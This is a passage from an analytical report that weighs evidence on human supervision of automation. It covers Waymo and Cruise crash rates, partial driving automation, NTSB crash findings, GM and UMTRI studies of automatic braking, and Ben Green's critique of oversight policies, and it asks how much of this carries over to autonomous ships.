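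These results don't hold for driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates within San Francisco. Driverless Waymo cars crashed less often per mile than Uber drivers, while driverless Cruise cars crashed more often. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the Uber drivers. The samples were too small for firm conclusions, and the Uber figures came from 2020, when the pandemic had changed traffic. Cruise stopped driverless operations in 2023, so the recent good results come from the company that kept operating and chose to publish its mileage.

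Waymo still involves people through remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere help a car that needs it. The federal data don't show how much this help contributes to safety.

### Cars that a driver has to watch

Many new cars offer partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. This is very close to supervised autonomy on a ship. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) looked for a safety benefit from partial automation in police-reported crashes from 17 US states. It compared Nissan and BMW cars that had the feature with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance functions, such as automatic braking.

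The BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes on major highways. The Nissans did have fewer crashes there, but they also had fewer on slow roads, where drivers would hardly have used the system. Something else about the cars or their owners, such as better headlights, probably explains the difference. Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. She didn't know whether the systems were on when the cars crashed, so she could have missed a small benefit or harm.

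NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how supervision failed in two crashes that killed three people. In San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 mph. The data show no braking or steering by the driver or the system in either crash. The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's central screen. A camera was supposed to detect inattention, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and speeding, and was probably using a phone.

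The Philadelphia car detected the vehicle ahead 0.4 seconds before impact, about 13 metres away. It didn't brake, because the system had low confidence that the object was a threat. The NTSB thinks only the radar had picked it up, and notes that false alarms are a greater concern for automatic braking than for a warning. The car requested a warning, but only in the last 0.2 seconds. A buzzer likewise has a lower threshold than an autopilot, but in this crash even the warning threshold was too high to help.

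The crash records for partial automation also have gaps. Senator Markey's office has complained to the US road safety regulator that Tesla receives no automatic report if a crash destroys the car's data link, so its figures may leave out some of the worst crashes.

Comparing these results with Waymo's doesn't show that supervision makes cars less safe, because Waymo's taxis have more expensive sensors and work in chosen areas, while private owners use partial automation wherever they like. The data show that the taxis drive well without a driver and that other, more limited cars gain little from partial automation supervised by a driver. They can't show how adding a supervisor to a Waymo or removing the driver from a Ford would affect safety.

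### A warning against a brake

Comparing cars that differ mainly in what the system does after detecting a vehicle ahead gives a fairer test of warning against acting. *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) matched 10.9 million cars to police reports from 14 states. Some cars had a collision alert, and others also had automatic braking. The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind, which the system shouldn't affect. If cars without the system strike 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with it strike 55 for every 100, the estimated reduction is 45%.

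| System | Fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Fewer such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 20% | 25% |
| Alert and braking, camera | 40% | 55% |
| Alert and braking, radar or radar with camera | 45% | 58% |

Automatic braking reduced crashes by a further quarter to a third compared with the alert alone. Crashes in which cars drifted off the road fell by 8% with a warning and by 17% with a system that also steered. The warning may have been less effective partly because drivers switch off lane warnings that annoy them. Leslie and colleagues cite earlier data showing that relatively few drivers used their lane warnings.

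General Motors paid for the study, and three of the five researchers worked there. Buyers also weren't assigned their cars at random, although the analysis adjusted for 13 factors, including age, speed limit and alcohol. The University of Michigan's transport institute (UMTRI) has since studied about 12 million cars from model years 2020 to 2024. UMTRI (2026) reports that automatic braking reduced injury crashes into the vehicle ahead by 57%, but gives no figure for the alert alone.

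On the available evidence, automatic braking prevents many crashes, while partial automation prevents few or none. With automatic braking, the person drives and the system steps in if the person fails. With partial automation, the system drives and the person has to notice when it fails. A ship's system could work like automatic braking, leaving the watchkeeper in charge and turning the ship only if the watchkeeper hasn't acted in time.

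### Oversight as an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. He argues that requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because a nominal human check gives false reassurance. Agencies can adopt a faulty system, and its maker can avoid blame. Unlike the "moral crumple zone", this argument is mainly about how the system gets approved.

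Partial automation in cars fits this quite well. A system that misses stationary cars at night would be hard to sell as fully self-driving, but a manufacturer can sell it if the buyer agrees to supervise it. The MASS Code could have the same effect if a flag state accepts a weak lookout system because an officer is supposed to stay ready to take over.

In the pooled experiments, people added most when the AI performed worse than they did, which is the case Green worries about. This is evidence that people do correct poor machines. However, the participants worked through one case after another in short sessions, rather than waiting for a rare failure in a system that had worked all week.

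Another reply is to give the overseer better conditions, which is roughly the NTSB's approach. It wants national performance standards for the cameras that monitor drivers, and it criticises Ford for letting drivers disable automatic braking. These changes may well help, but the need for them also supports part of Green's case, since requiring drivers to pay attention hadn't been enough.

Oversight serves purposes other than accuracy. A skipper accused of discarding fish may reasonably want a person to hear the case even if the program makes fewer mistakes. Green doesn't propose abolishing oversight, but he wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed form works and to submit that evidence for public review before adopting the system. For ships, this would mean testing officers with realistic failures before approval, and cost seems to be the only reasonable objection to that.

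### How much carries over to a vessel

Cancers are rare in breast screening, at seven or eight per thousand mammograms, which is close to the five hazards per thousand tracked objects in the invented week on the fishing boat. But a radiologist judges every image, while a watchkeeper may have nothing to judge for hours. Mammography is therefore a better guide to how an officer will handle alerts than to how one will supervise a ship that steers itself. Partial automation in cars is a closer comparison for supervision, and the pooled experiments are a weaker one because they gave participants a steady supply of cases.

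The rarity of serious ship collisions also makes a reduction hard to measure. At the human crash rate, Waymo's taxis would have had about 203 crashes, but they had 64, a difference that is easy to detect. Over the same number of nautical miles, ships sailing at 12 knots for 250 days a year would have only about seven serious collisions at the rate assumed earlier for lookout cameras.

The time available varies even more. A mammogram can wait for a second opinion, so the trial applies best to catch footage, and perhaps to whale alerts on slow ships. The evidence on automatic braking applies best where people can't react in time, such as at a winch. It is a weaker guide to steering, because braking is nearly always safe for a car about to hit something, but a ship's evasive turn may not be. It supports automatic action in an emergency only if the system can find a safe action.

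Hospitals learn about many of their misses because the woman returns with cancer and doctors can re-examine the old image. Road crashes leave police reports, though incomplete ones. At sea, an unnoticed near miss leaves no record, and officers who reject an alert at night may never find out whether they were right. This makes it harder for them to learn when to trust the machine, as people in the more successful experiments seem to have done.

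Finally, mammograms are taken in easier conditions than images at sea, by similar machines in clean rooms with the patient standing still. Even so, when the British researchers tried Google's program at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the program needed a new threshold. Images from a camera on a rolling ship, with salt on its lens, will vary more than that within a single voyage. Waymo's sensors also had easier conditions, since only two of the 64 crashes happened on a wet road. The Ford crashes happened in conditions closer to those at sea. Ford told investigators that it doesn't expect current systems combining radar and cameras to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. An unlit fishing boat stopped ahead of a ship is usually harder to detect than a car.
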